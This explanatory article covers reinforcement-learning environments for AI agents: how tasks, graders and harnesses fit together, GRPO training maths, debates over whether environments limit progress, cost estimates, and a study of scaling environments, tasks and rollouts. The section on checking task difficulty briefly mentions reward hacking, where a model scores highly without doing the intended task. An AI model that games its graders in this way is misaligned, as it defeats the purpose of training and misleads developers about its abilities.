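# Are reinforcement-learning environments the main limit on AI agents, and who controls them?

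## What is a reinforcement-learning environment?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies now use it to train agents, which are language models connected to tools. Agents can run commands, edit files or click buttons, and they choose each step after seeing the result of the last. An environment is the real or simulated software in which an agent acts. It consists of the actions the agent can take and the state those actions change. For example, an environment can be a copy of a code repository, or a clone of a spreadsheet program or holiday-rental website.

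Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment startups for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. They call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck to better models, and describe a market largely hidden from the public. Judging either claim requires knowing something about what an environment does during training.

### One task from start to finish

DeepChem is an open-source Python library for chemistry. One of its users reported that when a row was removed from a ten-row dataset, the dataset's shape still showed ten rows. The fix, written by a person, added one line to one file. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) give this bug as an example of the tasks they used. They started with a public collection of 21,336 tasks and filtered it down to 7,249.

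The task consists of the bug report, a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, and a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on a correct repair. Training begins by copying the snapshot into a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent can't damage anything outside it. The agent reads the bug report, then works in turns, writing its reasoning and exactly one command in each. The sandbox runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads before its next turn. The agent can use ordinary Unix shell commands, an edit command that replaces chosen lines of a file, a few search and navigation tools, and a submit command that ends the attempt. To fix the DeepChem bug, a sensible agent would write a short script that reproduces the wrong shape, find the function that writes rows back to disk, repair it, rerun the script and submit.

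The grader then builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that nine remain. The reward is 1 if the agent's code passes the tests and 0 if it does not. Golubev and colleagues based the reward on this outcome alone, except for a penalty that grew with every turn past the tenth.

One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, or trajectory. Language models choose their words partly at random, so rollouts of the same task differ, and Golubev and colleagues ran ten of each. In the first stage of training, each round covered 300 tasks, for a total of 3,000 rollouts. The algorithm compared the scores within each set of ten and adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the commands in the higher-scoring rollouts slightly more probable. The next round started from the adjusted model.

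The model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is open-weight (anyone can download its parameters). It initially solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test made of real software bugs. Supervised training first raised its score to 20%, mostly by teaching it to format its commands properly, and more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%.

### Environment, task, grader, harness

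Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish environments from tasks in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*. An environment is a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a rule for how each action changes the state. A task adds a goal, defined by a reward function, a starting state, a stopping condition and a factor that discounts later rewards. For example, a maze is an environment, and finding the exit and patrolling the corridors are two tasks inside it. For a language-model agent, a task is essentially an instruction, a starting state and a grader. The grader, which many researchers call a verifier, can be a program, as in the DeepChem case, or a second language model that scores the result against written criteria.

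The harness, or scaffold, is the code between the model and the environment. It finds the command in the model's text, passes it to the right tool, returns the output and trims the history when it grows too long. The sandbox is only where a rollout runs. The training system behind *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses separate components to request text from the model, execute the tool calls in that text and score the finished rollout. Each coding rollout keeps its own sandbox throughout.

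Writers use these terms much more loosely than these definitions suggest. *ClawLoop* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the sandboxed execution environment itself. Lee's *The Training Grounds* (2026) counts the tasks, harness and grader as parts of the environment, and traditional reinforcement-learning theory likewise includes the reward function in it. Barber and Denain note that a clone of a spreadsheet program might hold hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment commonly holds one, because preparing another repository snapshot takes little work.

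This makes it misleading to compare published counts of environments. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SWE-Gym as a single environment with 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories. *Tmax* (2026) describes a dataset of 13,565 environments for agents that work in a command-line terminal.

### How a score changes the model

A bare reward of 1 or 0 does not say whether a rollout went better than expected. Older methods train a second model to estimate that. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does without one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and compares several rollouts of the same task with each other. Each rollout receives an advantage:

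advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of eight rollouts by default, which is a common size. Suppose that two of eight rollouts on the DeepChem task pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token (word fragment) in the two successful rollouts more probable and every token in the six failures less probable, in proportion to those numbers. Rarer successes count for more, so a lone success among eight would get about +2.65.

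The method assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so a pointless command in a successful rollout is reinforced as much as the command that fixed the bug. Golubev and colleagues list this among the open problems in training on long attempts.

If all eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 1, and if all eight fail, it is 0. In both cases every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, the task does not change the weights, and the computing time used on it is wasted.

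Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact for pass-or-fail rewards. They prove that a GRPO update on one task equals the difference between what the successes and the failures have in common, on average, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. With k successes among G rollouts, that multiplier is √(k(G − k)) / G. It peaks at 0.5 for an even split, stands at 0.43 for two successes in eight, and falls to zero for a unanimous group. (The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves aside the limits that real systems place on the size of a step.)

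If the model passes a task with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for one small model. They found that 44% of the problems would yield no signal with groups of 8 attempts, and 17% with groups of 64. These percentages would differ for another model or set of tasks.

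### Why tasks need graded difficulty

A model's pass rate on a task is the share of its rollouts that the grader accepts. If a hard task has a pass rate of 2%, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%, in a group of 8 rollouts and 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, in a group of 64. With groups of 8, about 85% of attempts at this task would therefore use eight full rollouts without changing the model. This is consistent with Barber and Denain's interviews, in which several people wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

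When a model's measured pass rate on a task is zero, the task may be too hard for now, or it may be impossible because the instruction is incomplete or the test is broken. One way to find out is to have a person try to solve the task without seeing the answer. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an automatic check in which the grader must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state where the work is done. This catches graders that reject the reference solution or reward doing nothing. It does not catch graders that accept other wrong solutions, which allow reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

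Tasks become too easy as training succeeds. Once a model passes a task 95% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight are unanimous successes. Builders retire tasks well before that. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested moving on at about 70%. Between their two training stages, Golubev and colleagues dropped tasks that the model solved two-thirds of the time, along with those it had never solved. The second-stage pool held 2,028 tasks. The more likely reason for such a low threshold is to save rollouts for tasks that the model mostly fails. Avoiding unanimous groups can't justify it, since only about 6% of groups of eight are unanimous at a 70% pass rate.

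Builders therefore want tasks that range in difficulty. Barber and Denain report one suggested mix, in which some tasks have pass rates of 0%, some 5% and some 30%, with the expectation that the first group becomes learnable after some training on the others. The best mix depends on the model. For a model with 3 billion parameters, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports steadier training and larger gains from relatively easy, short tasks than from harder or longer ones. Measuring difficulty also takes many rollouts. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) estimates it from eight, which is enough to separate easy tasks from hard ones but not to separate very hard tasks from impossible ones, because a task with a 2% pass rate would show no successes in 85% of such measurements.

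Trainers can stretch a badly matched pool in several ways.

- *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples extra tasks and discards every unanimous group. Added last to a series of changes, this step raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.
- *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that such filtering throws away the hard tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and gives those tasks more rollouts instead.
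- Partial credit is another option. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, work at the data company Surge AI and trained a model on office tasks that it rarely completed. In four attempts per task, only 16.8% of tasks saw a full pass, but 82.7% produced some reward once the graders scored individual criteria and low-scoring attempts earned a little for effort.

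None of this helps with tasks that the model has already mastered. Those need replacing.

### Three uses of one environment

Environments are used mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for this use outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

The second use is evaluation. If the model's weights are not updated, the same task tests the agent instead of training it. This is why Prime Intellect, a company that runs an environment hub (a public registry where people publish, version and reuse environments), calls training environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing". But the same tasks cannot be used for both training and evaluation at once. Testing whether a skill carries over to new software requires a held-out environment, one that the developer has kept out of training.

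Environments also produce examples for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate rollouts that the grader accepted. Pan and colleagues collected 491 successful rollouts in SWE-Gym from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. For their warm-up, Golubev and colleagues ran their own model ten times on each task and kept the 6,548 rollouts that passed, so they needed no stronger model. Supervised training can use a single good rollout of a task, whereas GRPO needs several with different outcomes. Supervised training therefore suits tasks where good examples are easy to get but reliable graders are not.

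### From maths problems to office software

Researchers developed reinforcement learning on grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. Its recent wave of use in language models began with OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same approach, with simple rules that compare a final answer with the known one or run the model's code. Such problems barely need an environment, since the model writes an answer and a rule checks it. Tasks set in whole code repositories take far more preparation. The 2,438 tasks of SWE-Gym took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor-core hours to set up and validate. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the next growth to be in business software tasks, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes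 a pipeline that generates office tasks ending in a spreadsheet, a document or a set of slides, and grades them with a mix of mechanical checks and a model's judgement. Attempts have also grown longer. Successful attempts at SWE-Gym tasks averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, while those at Mehta and colleagues' office tasks typically took 30 to 40 turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. One of the benchmarks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) allows an agent eight hours per task, so a group of eight attempts that all get the same score could waste 64 hours of agent time.

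## Why are environments said to be the bottleneck?

The argument that environments are the bottleneck starts with a comparison to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

1. Pretraining could draw on the internet, an enormous stock of text that people had already written for their own purposes.
2. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with graders, and no comparable stock of those exists.
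3. So people have to build the tasks.
4. Training on poor tasks wastes computing power.
5. Therefore the supply of good tasks and environments, more than computing power or algorithms, limits how fast agents improve.

Step 4 is the best supported. Under GRPO, a task that a model always or never solves produces no update, and a faulty grader can train the model to do the wrong thing. Barber and Denain conclude that adding computing power without varied, well-made tasks risks wasting much of it.

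But steps 1 to 4 show only that developers need good tasks, which could be true even if good tasks were plentiful. Environments are the bottleneck only if builders also can't expand the supply of good tasks as fast as developers expand their computing power, and much of the disagreement is about that. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that its revenue was limited by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

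The best-known essays making this argument are from 2025, but researchers still repeat it. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), a paper on training models to simulate environments, calls the availability, diversity and scalability of environments "a fundamental bottleneck".

### Does reinforcement learning have an internet?

In a 2025 essay, *The Only Important Technology Is the Internet*, the AI researcher Kevin Lu credits modern language models more to the internet than to inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind them. The internet supplied vast amounts of varied text, and people kept adding to it because they found it useful, so nobody had to commission a training set. Lu thinks reinforcement learning still lacks a source of data that suits it as well as the internet suits language models.

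Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement-learning environments and sells them to leading AI developers, makes the most detailed case. It stands to gain if developers accept the argument, which is a reason to check its calculations. In the Mechanize essay *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) compare the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero with the language model GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code. They attribute the difference mainly to training data.

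The example supports the modest point that what a system trains on determines what it can do, since more Go games would not have taught AlphaGo Zero to write. It is weak evidence about whether environments are scarce, because AlphaGo Zero made as many games as it needed by playing against itself.

Morris (2025), in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, rejects step 2. Morris calls scaling many environments at once messy and complicated, and proposes applying reinforcement learning to next-token prediction on the web. The model reasons before guessing how a text continues, and earns a reward if the guess matches. Every document then supplies both questions and answers, so the internet can serve as the missing corpus. This might teach general reasoning, but web pages don't react to the model's actions, so an agent can't learn from them what happens after it deletes a file or submits a form.

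Step 2 is only partly true for software. SWE-Gym's tasks took people only about five minutes each to prepare, because programmers had already written the code, reported the bugs and fixed them in public. Few people publish comparable records of their work on insurance claims or hospital accounts.

### What would make environments the binding constraint?

A binding constraint is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would raise performance most. Comparing inputs requires a common measure of increase, such as percentages or dollars, and the choice can change which input is the binding constraint. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on environments and $10 billion on computing power. Spending 10% more on environments would raise its agent's score by 2 points, and spending 10% more on computing power would raise it by 3. Computing power gives the larger gain for the same percentage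 increase, but the extra environments cost $100 million and the extra computing power costs $1 billion, so environments give nearly seven times as much per dollar.

A developer in that position would buy environments until the returns evened out. If the gap persists, developers must be short of something money can't quickly buy, such as experts or people able to manage them. A small environment budget can therefore mean either that environments matter less or that developers can't find enough good ones to buy.

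People use "bottleneck" for at least three claims:

- Environments are the single limit. More computing power or better algorithms would add almost nothing until developers have better environments. Besiroglu and colleagues come close to this with their heading "Good RL environments are the bottleneck".
- Environments are one of several inputs that must grow together. More computing power still helps, but it helps less if the tasks stay the same.
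- Environments limit only some domains or some developers. Mathematics might have plenty of tasks while legal work has almost none, and a company with few engineers might lack environments that a larger rival has.

The first two differ in what happens when only computing power increases. Let E be the supply of environments and C the amount of computing power, each measured in suitable units. If environments are the single limit, E is smaller than C and performance behaves like the smaller of the two, so doubling C has no effect. If the inputs must grow together, performance might behave like E^α × C^β. With illustrative values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, doubling computing power alone raises performance by 23%, and doubling both raises it by 32%. The single-limit claim can therefore be tested by adding computing power while keeping the environments fixed, and seeing whether progress stops.

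Besiroglu and colleagues often argue for something closest to the third claim. They accept that current methods will produce AIs that prove theorems and solve hard puzzles, but they are concerned about work that a short script can't score, such as engineering infrastructure that survives failures and attacks or constructing legal arguments that win in court. They also call experts' tacit knowledge the bottleneck, which is consistent if that knowledge reaches the model through well-built environments.

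None of the three claims implies that better environments would suddenly accelerate AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly dismisses the argument that such environments will push progress above its existing trend.

### Six thousand years of tasks

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), another Mechanize essay, estimates how many tasks reinforcement learning would need if developers used as much computing power for it as for pretraining. The essay measures the tasks by how long a person would take to do them. It says DeepSeek-R1 was trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each would take a person 50,000 hours, or just under six years of continuous work. It puts the computing power used for R1's reinforcement learning at 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Matching pretraining would take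 about 6 × 10^26, a thousand times more, so the six years become 6,000. The essay treats 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, and compares it with the total human effort behind the video game GTA V or the operating system Windows Server 2008.

This multiplication assumes that nothing else changes. The computing power used to generate rollouts is a product of five quantities:

computing power = distinct tasks × passes through them × rollouts per pass × tokens per rollout × computation per token

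Barnett and colleagues hold the number of passes and rollouts fixed in their calculation, but acknowledge that they have little data on how either will change. They also assume that the model stays the same size and that a minute of human work keeps corresponding to the same number of tokens.

The starting figure is wrong too. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 600,000 items were examples for supervised training, covering code, science and logic as well as mathematics. DeepSeek made them by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the correct ones. The paper gives clearer figures for R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, for a total of 332,800 questions over 1.6 passes through the dataset. That implies about 208,000 distinct questions, or two years of nonstop human work at five minutes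 each.

With the rest of the calculation unchanged, a thousandfold increase now gives 2,000 years of tasks. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, and a developer that sampled 64 would need only 500 years of tasks to use the same computing power. If its model also needed ten times as much computation per token, the figure would drop to 50 years. Passing through the tasks once instead of 1.6 times would raise the original 2,000 years to 3,200.

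The 10,000-year estimate could therefore be off by a factor of ten or more. But unless developers put nearly all their additional computing power into larger models and repeated attempts, they will still need many times more tasks than DeepSeek had for R1-Zero. Even 50 years' worth of tasks would be 25 times that supply.

The estimate also measures how long people would take to solve the tasks, which can differ greatly from the time needed to build them. A programmer may have spent days on a bug that takes five minutes to turn into a task, while a short office task may require building a working copy of an expensive program. Tasks that would take people six thousand years to solve could therefore take much less or much more time to build.

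### Software as a source of tasks

Barnett and colleagues propose to fill the gap with what they call replication training, in which a model has to duplicate existing software. Each task has a detailed specification and a reference implementation, a program that already behaves correctly. The model writes its own version, and the grader checks whether the two behave identically. For a program that encrypts files, the grader could give both versions the same files and passwords and compare the results byte by byte.

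Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with small command-line tools for obscure hashing and encryption algorithms, then moving on to websites, professional software and games. Recreating a 10,000-line encryption tool would require the model to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working when something fails, which they say current agents struggle to do. The original program already defines the required behaviour, so no one has to decide what counts as a good answer.

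In effect, this uses published software as a source of tasks for reinforcement learning, much as pretraining uses the internet as a source of text. If it worked at scale, step 2 of the bottleneck argument would no longer hold for programming, and the scarce input would become the work of converting programs into tasks. Barnett and colleagues say that writing thorough tests for these tasks takes substantial engineering effort, and a test on a few inputs would accept a program that handles only those inputs. They also concede that software engineers rarely have to copy a program exactly, except in work such as moving it to a new system. They don't expect this training to automate all work, since a model could become an excellent programmer without learning to manage people or plan outside software.

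### How much is a good task worth?

A further Mechanize calculation concerns price. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay far more for each task, because training on it costs so much. They take $15 per million tokens, the price that customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, as the cost of computing power. Their experience was that rollouts on the most advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they expected this to grow fivefold within a year. With 64 rollouts per task, the sum is:

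500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 = $480 per task

Reusing the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues compare paying only $100 for such a task to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They predicted in August 2025 that developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars per task.

Each assumption can be changed separately. The figure of 64 rollouts, attributed to DeepSeek-R1, should be 16. The $15 price is what the developer could earn by selling the computing power to customers instead. This is a fair measure of cost if customers would buy every spare hour at the list price. Otherwise it is too high, because the list price includes a profit margin. It is also too high for command output in an agent's transcript, because the model reads that text and providers usually charge less for reading than for writing. However, the price leaves out the computation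 needed to update the model's weights. The table uses $5 per million tokens as an example of a lower cost.

| Assumptions | One training run | Five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues: 500,000 tokens, $15 per million, 64 rollouts | $480 | $2,400 |
| Same, with $5 per million tokens | $160 | $800 |
| Same, with 16 rollouts | $120 | $600 |
| Same, with 100,000 tokens | $96 | $480 |
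| All three changes together | $8 | $40 |

DeepSeek's own costs were lower still. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training R1-Zero cost $202,000, or about $1 per distinct question and 4 cents per rollout. Erdil and colleagues assume $7.50 per rollout. R1-Zero answered self-contained questions, so its costs are a poor guide to the cost of training an agent that works for hours, but they show how much the $7.50 estimate depends on attempts being long.

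Whether it is worth paying more for a task depends on how its price compares with the computing power spent on it. Consider a choice between a $100 task and a $1,000 task. If each uses $2,400 of computing power, the totals are $2,500 and $3,400, and the more expensive task is worth buying if it teaches the model at least 36% more. If each uses $40, the totals are $140 and $1,040, and the more expensive task has to teach more than seven times as much. The case for paying more for good tasks therefore gets stronger as attempts get longer and training gets more expensive.

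Erdil and colleagues call data and computing power "complementary" and expect spending on both to rise in proportion. This leaves the ratio between them open, so it doesn't support an exact price for the task. Under the formula E^α × C^β, a developer gets the most from a fixed budget by dividing it between environments and computing power in the ratio α to β. With the earlier values of 0.1 and 0.3, $2,400 of computing power would justify $800 of spending on the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000, which fits a wide range of ratios.

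Mechanize's two estimates are also hard to combine. A thousand times 600,000 five-minute problems is 600 million tasks, which would cost $1.44 trillion at $2,400 each. If each task instead took a person eight hours, 6,000 years of work would amount to about 6.6 million tasks and cost about $16 billion. The company's account therefore requires tasks far longer than DeepSeek's, or a method such as replication training that makes most of them much cheaper than $2,400. But Erdil and colleagues predict a move from cheap generated tasks to ones that specialists spend months crafting individually.

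### Learning from the world instead

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the prominent reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) also argue that AI developers have used or will soon use most of the human data that could still improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. They expect any fixed method of generating synthetic data to fall behind as the model gets better. They conclude that agents need data from their own interactions, because that data becomes more challenging as the agents improve.

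AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. A single checker can grade proofs of any number of statements, so a shortage of separate environments was not the obstacle in this case. This supports the claim that environments limit only some domains.

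Silver and Sutton describe a future quite different from a catalogue of purchased tasks. They want agents to learn from long streams of experience and build on what they learn over months or years, whereas current training mostly uses short, separate attempts. They also want grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action rather than from a person's advance judgement of it. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Other settings could use exam results, costs, error rates and energy use. A reward function could combine such signals according to the user's goal and adjust to the user's feedback.

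A coding task's test suite is partly grounded, since it measures what the code does when run. But someone chose the goal and the tests beforehand, and the episode ends when the agent submits its code. In this respect, purchased environments resemble those of what Silver and Sutton call the era of simulation, when systems mastered games with precisely defined rewards but failed to extend that success to open-ended problems.

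If agents could learn safely from ordinary use, step 3 would weaken, because the world would supply many of the tasks. Silver and Sutton expect "no shortage of grounded signals" once agents have rich connections to the world. But they point out that waiting for the results of experiments on drugs or materials would slow learning. A company would also object to an agent learning accounting by making mistakes in its accounts. Besiroglu and colleagues present built environments as a substitute until AIs can learn through trial and error in the real world, so the two essays disagree less about how agents will eventually learn than about what to build now.

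### More attempts, more tasks or more environments

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to separate the several meanings of "scaling environments". They treat an environment as a set of executable rules, including what the agent observes and what signals it gets back. Developers can then scale three things.

Trajectory scaling collects more or better rollouts of the same tasks. In the DeepChem example, that means more attempts at the same bug. Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting states under the same rules, such as other bugs that the agent can fix with the same shell commands. Environment scaling changes the rules. An agent used to a shell might have to use a spreadsheet's menus or a booking system that rejects changes after a deadline.

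Two programs are the same environment for training purposes if no sequence of actions would let the agent tell them apart, even if their code differs. By this standard, a thousand containers that accept the same commands and differ only in their files and goals are closer to a thousand tasks than to a thousand environments.

Mechanize's first estimate doesn't account for this distinction. Barnett and colleagues say broad skills will require training across thousands of diverse environments, but their figure of 6,000 years measures only total task time. Developers could reach that total by training an agent only on Python bugs and still have one that fails at spreadsheet tasks.

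Zhang and colleagues express the same point as a difference between two goals. Task scaling improves an agent's expected score in one environment, while environment scaling improves its average score over many. They measure the mismatch as the average absolute difference between the agent's score in the original environment and its score in each of the others. If an agent scores 80% in the spreadsheet program it trained on and 40% in two unfamiliar ones, the average over all three programs, counting the original as zero, is (0 + 40 + 40) / 3, or about 27 points. Adding tasks in one program can leave this mismatch unchanged. Experiments are needed to determine how large it is for real agents and how much extra environments reduce it.

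They also agree that careful human design is often the fastest way to make good environments. Their argument applies to agents that must adapt when the rules change, and they largely accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules. On this view, a company automating its own stable accounting system may need only more accounting tasks, while a developer selling one agent to thousands of companies needs environments with different rules.

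## What happens when environments are added?

To find out whether extra environments help, researchers train copies of one model on different numbers of environments and test them all on the same problems. In the most detailed study of this kind, He and colleagues trained open-weight models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied three inputs one at a time: the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the average number of rollouts per task-environment pair. Two of their runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, used the same number of tokens and the same computing power but divided them differently among the three inputs, and their success rates differed by 14 percentage points.

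### Measuring the return on each input

Success rates are awkward to fit with a simple curve because they flatten out near 100%. He and colleagues convert them into a loss:

L = −log(success rate)

The logarithm is natural, so a success rate of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69 and 100% gives zero. Doubling the success rate always lowers the loss by 0.69, whether it goes from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

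They then assume that each input contributes its own term to the loss:

L = L∞ + A × E^−a + B × T^−b + C × R^−c

Here E is the number of environments, T the number of tasks and R the number of rollouts per pairing. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A, B and C set the size of the three terms, and the exponents a, b and c set how quickly each term shrinks as its input grows.

In the main test, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool and scored it on competition mathematics. To estimate the environment exponent, they trained it with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 environments, keeping the number of tasks at 10,240 and the rollouts at 8 per task-environment pairing. Every run had about 2 million rollouts and 1,000 weight updates, so runs with more environments did not get more training. The model visited each environment 32,000 times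 when there were 8 and 1,000 times when there were 256. Similar tests varied the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240 and the rollouts per pairing from 1 to 32.

| Input | Exponent | How much a doubling shrinks its term |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Rollouts per pairing | 0.11 | 7% |

The last column follows from the exponents. Doubling the environments multiplies their term by 2^−0.41, which is about 0.75.

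These percentages apply to each input's own term, and the terms differ in size. With He and colleagues' published constants, a pool of 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 rollouts per pairing has terms of about 0.35 for environments, 0.05 for tasks and 0.30 for rollouts. Doubling the environments would lower the loss by 0.086, enough to raise a success rate of 30% to nearly 33%. Doubling the rollouts would lower it by 0.022, and doubling the tasks by 0.008.

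He and his colleagues found the same order of exponents in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and domain they tried, with domains including software repair, websites, phone-style apps and web search. The environment exponent ranged from 0.35 to 0.46, the task exponent from 0.21 to 0.28 and the rollout exponent from 0.09 to 0.13. They stand by the order but not the exact values.

### A calibration run that disagrees

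Before the main runs, He and colleagues ran a smaller test on the same model and domain to choose values for the inputs they would hold fixed. The success rate rose from 28.1% with 64 environments to 30.4% with 128, 31.2% with 256 and 31.5% with 512. Their formula and constants imply that going from 64 environments to 512 should have raised the rate to about 40%.

The inputs also seem to rank differently in this test. Quadrupling the environments from 64 to 256 added 3.1 points, quadrupling the tasks added 3.0, and quadrupling the rollouts from 2 to 8 added 5.2. Extra rollouts also mean extra training, which may explain their larger gain but doesn't explain why adding environments helped so little. The plateau would make sense if the loss had a much higher floor than the published value of 0.10, because additional environments would then stop helping much sooner than the formula implies.

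These figures are hard to reconcile with an exponent of 0.41, so conclusions should not depend much on its exact value. The study's stronger evidence comes from a different experiment that does not rely on a fitted curve.

### New worlds, new structure and new content

All 256 of the mathematics environments are versions of one Python tool server. Only some keep variables from one call to the next. One version blocks a common numerical library, and another cuts off printed output after 200 characters. The definition used by He and colleagues counts two versions as different environments if they differ in their tools, the kind of state they store, how actions change that state or how the grader connects to them. This is close to Zhang and colleagues' test of whether an agent could tell two programs apart. But a developer that complains of a shortage of environments probably means new software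 rather than more variants of the same server.

He and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of variety:

- A new world is a different repository, app or website with its own state. The exponent is 0.44, so a doubling shrinks the term by 26%.
- New structure means different tools, feedback or grader connections around the same software. The exponent is 0.28 where the study could separate it from worlds, and a doubling shrinks the term by 18%.
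- New content means a different starting state or random seed in the same software with the same tools. The exponent is 0.07, and a doubling shrinks the term by 5%.

The 0.41 from the mathematics test belongs under structure, because that test had only one world. He and colleagues suggest that structure matters more in that test because there is no variety of worlds to have the same effect.

One experiment compared worlds with structure directly by keeping the number of environments at 64. The pools for software repair ranged from one repository with 64 structural variants to eight repositories with 8 variants each. Computing power, tasks and rollouts stayed the same. Success on SWE-bench Verified, which draws on 12 repositories that were not in the training pool, rose from 18.0% with one repository to 22.4% with two, 25.2% with four and 26.1% with eight. In a similar test with apps, success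 on tasks involving apps the model had never used rose from 28.1% to 36.5%.

A likely explanation is that a model trained on one repository can learn where its important files are and which commands usually work there. Most of that knowledge stays useful when the edit tool or the format of the test output changes. It becomes unreliable when a second repository is added, so training rewards habits that work in both, such as searching before editing. New content doesn't change the agent's actions or their effects, so the agent mostly meets situations it already knows how to handle. The exponent for new content was even lower than the one for repeated rollouts.

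The gains from new repositories shrank from 4.4 points to 2.8 and then 0.9, partly because each step also halved the number of variants per repository. A separate test with up to 11 repositories gave an exponent of 0.46, but results from one to 11 repositories are weak evidence of what would happen between 1,000 and 11,000. Structural variety was more firmly limited, because the generators in the study could produce only 384 distinct combinations of tools, feedback and state in each domain. To get more, someone would have had to design new kinds of variation.

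### Why extra tasks can be wasted

The formula above treats the inputs as independent, but He and colleagues found that they interact. They trained on many combinations of environments and tasks, and adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments. New problems for the same Python server have different answers but exercise the same few ways of using the tool. Once the model has learned those, more problems add little that carries over.

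A correction to the formula cancels part of the benefit of extra tasks, and cancels more of it when environments are scarce. It raises the share of variation that the formula explains from 93% to 98%. The effect is gradual. Repeating the task test with 64 environments instead of 256, and with fewer rollouts, lowered the task exponent only from 0.26 to 0.22. In datasets that put thousands of tasks in a handful of environments, extra tasks should stop helping early.

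### How much synthetic data is too much?

Developers can have a language model generate environments, tasks or rollouts instead of collecting them. He and colleagues estimated how much real data would have had the same effect as this synthetic data. When real and synthetic data were present in equal amounts, a synthetic environment was equivalent to about 0.71 real environments, a synthetic task to 0.54 real tasks and a synthetic rollout to 0.34 real rollouts.

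They also raised the ratio of synthetic to real data until performance fell. They define collapse as the point, past the best result, where success falls 5% below its level with real data alone. This happened at about 9.4 synthetic environments per real environment, 3.4 synthetic tasks per real task and 1.4 synthetic rollouts per real rollout. A developer with 20 real environments would therefore reach collapse at about 190 synthetic ones. The best results came at much lower ratios, about 2.4 for environments, 1.1 for tasks and 0.4 for rollouts.

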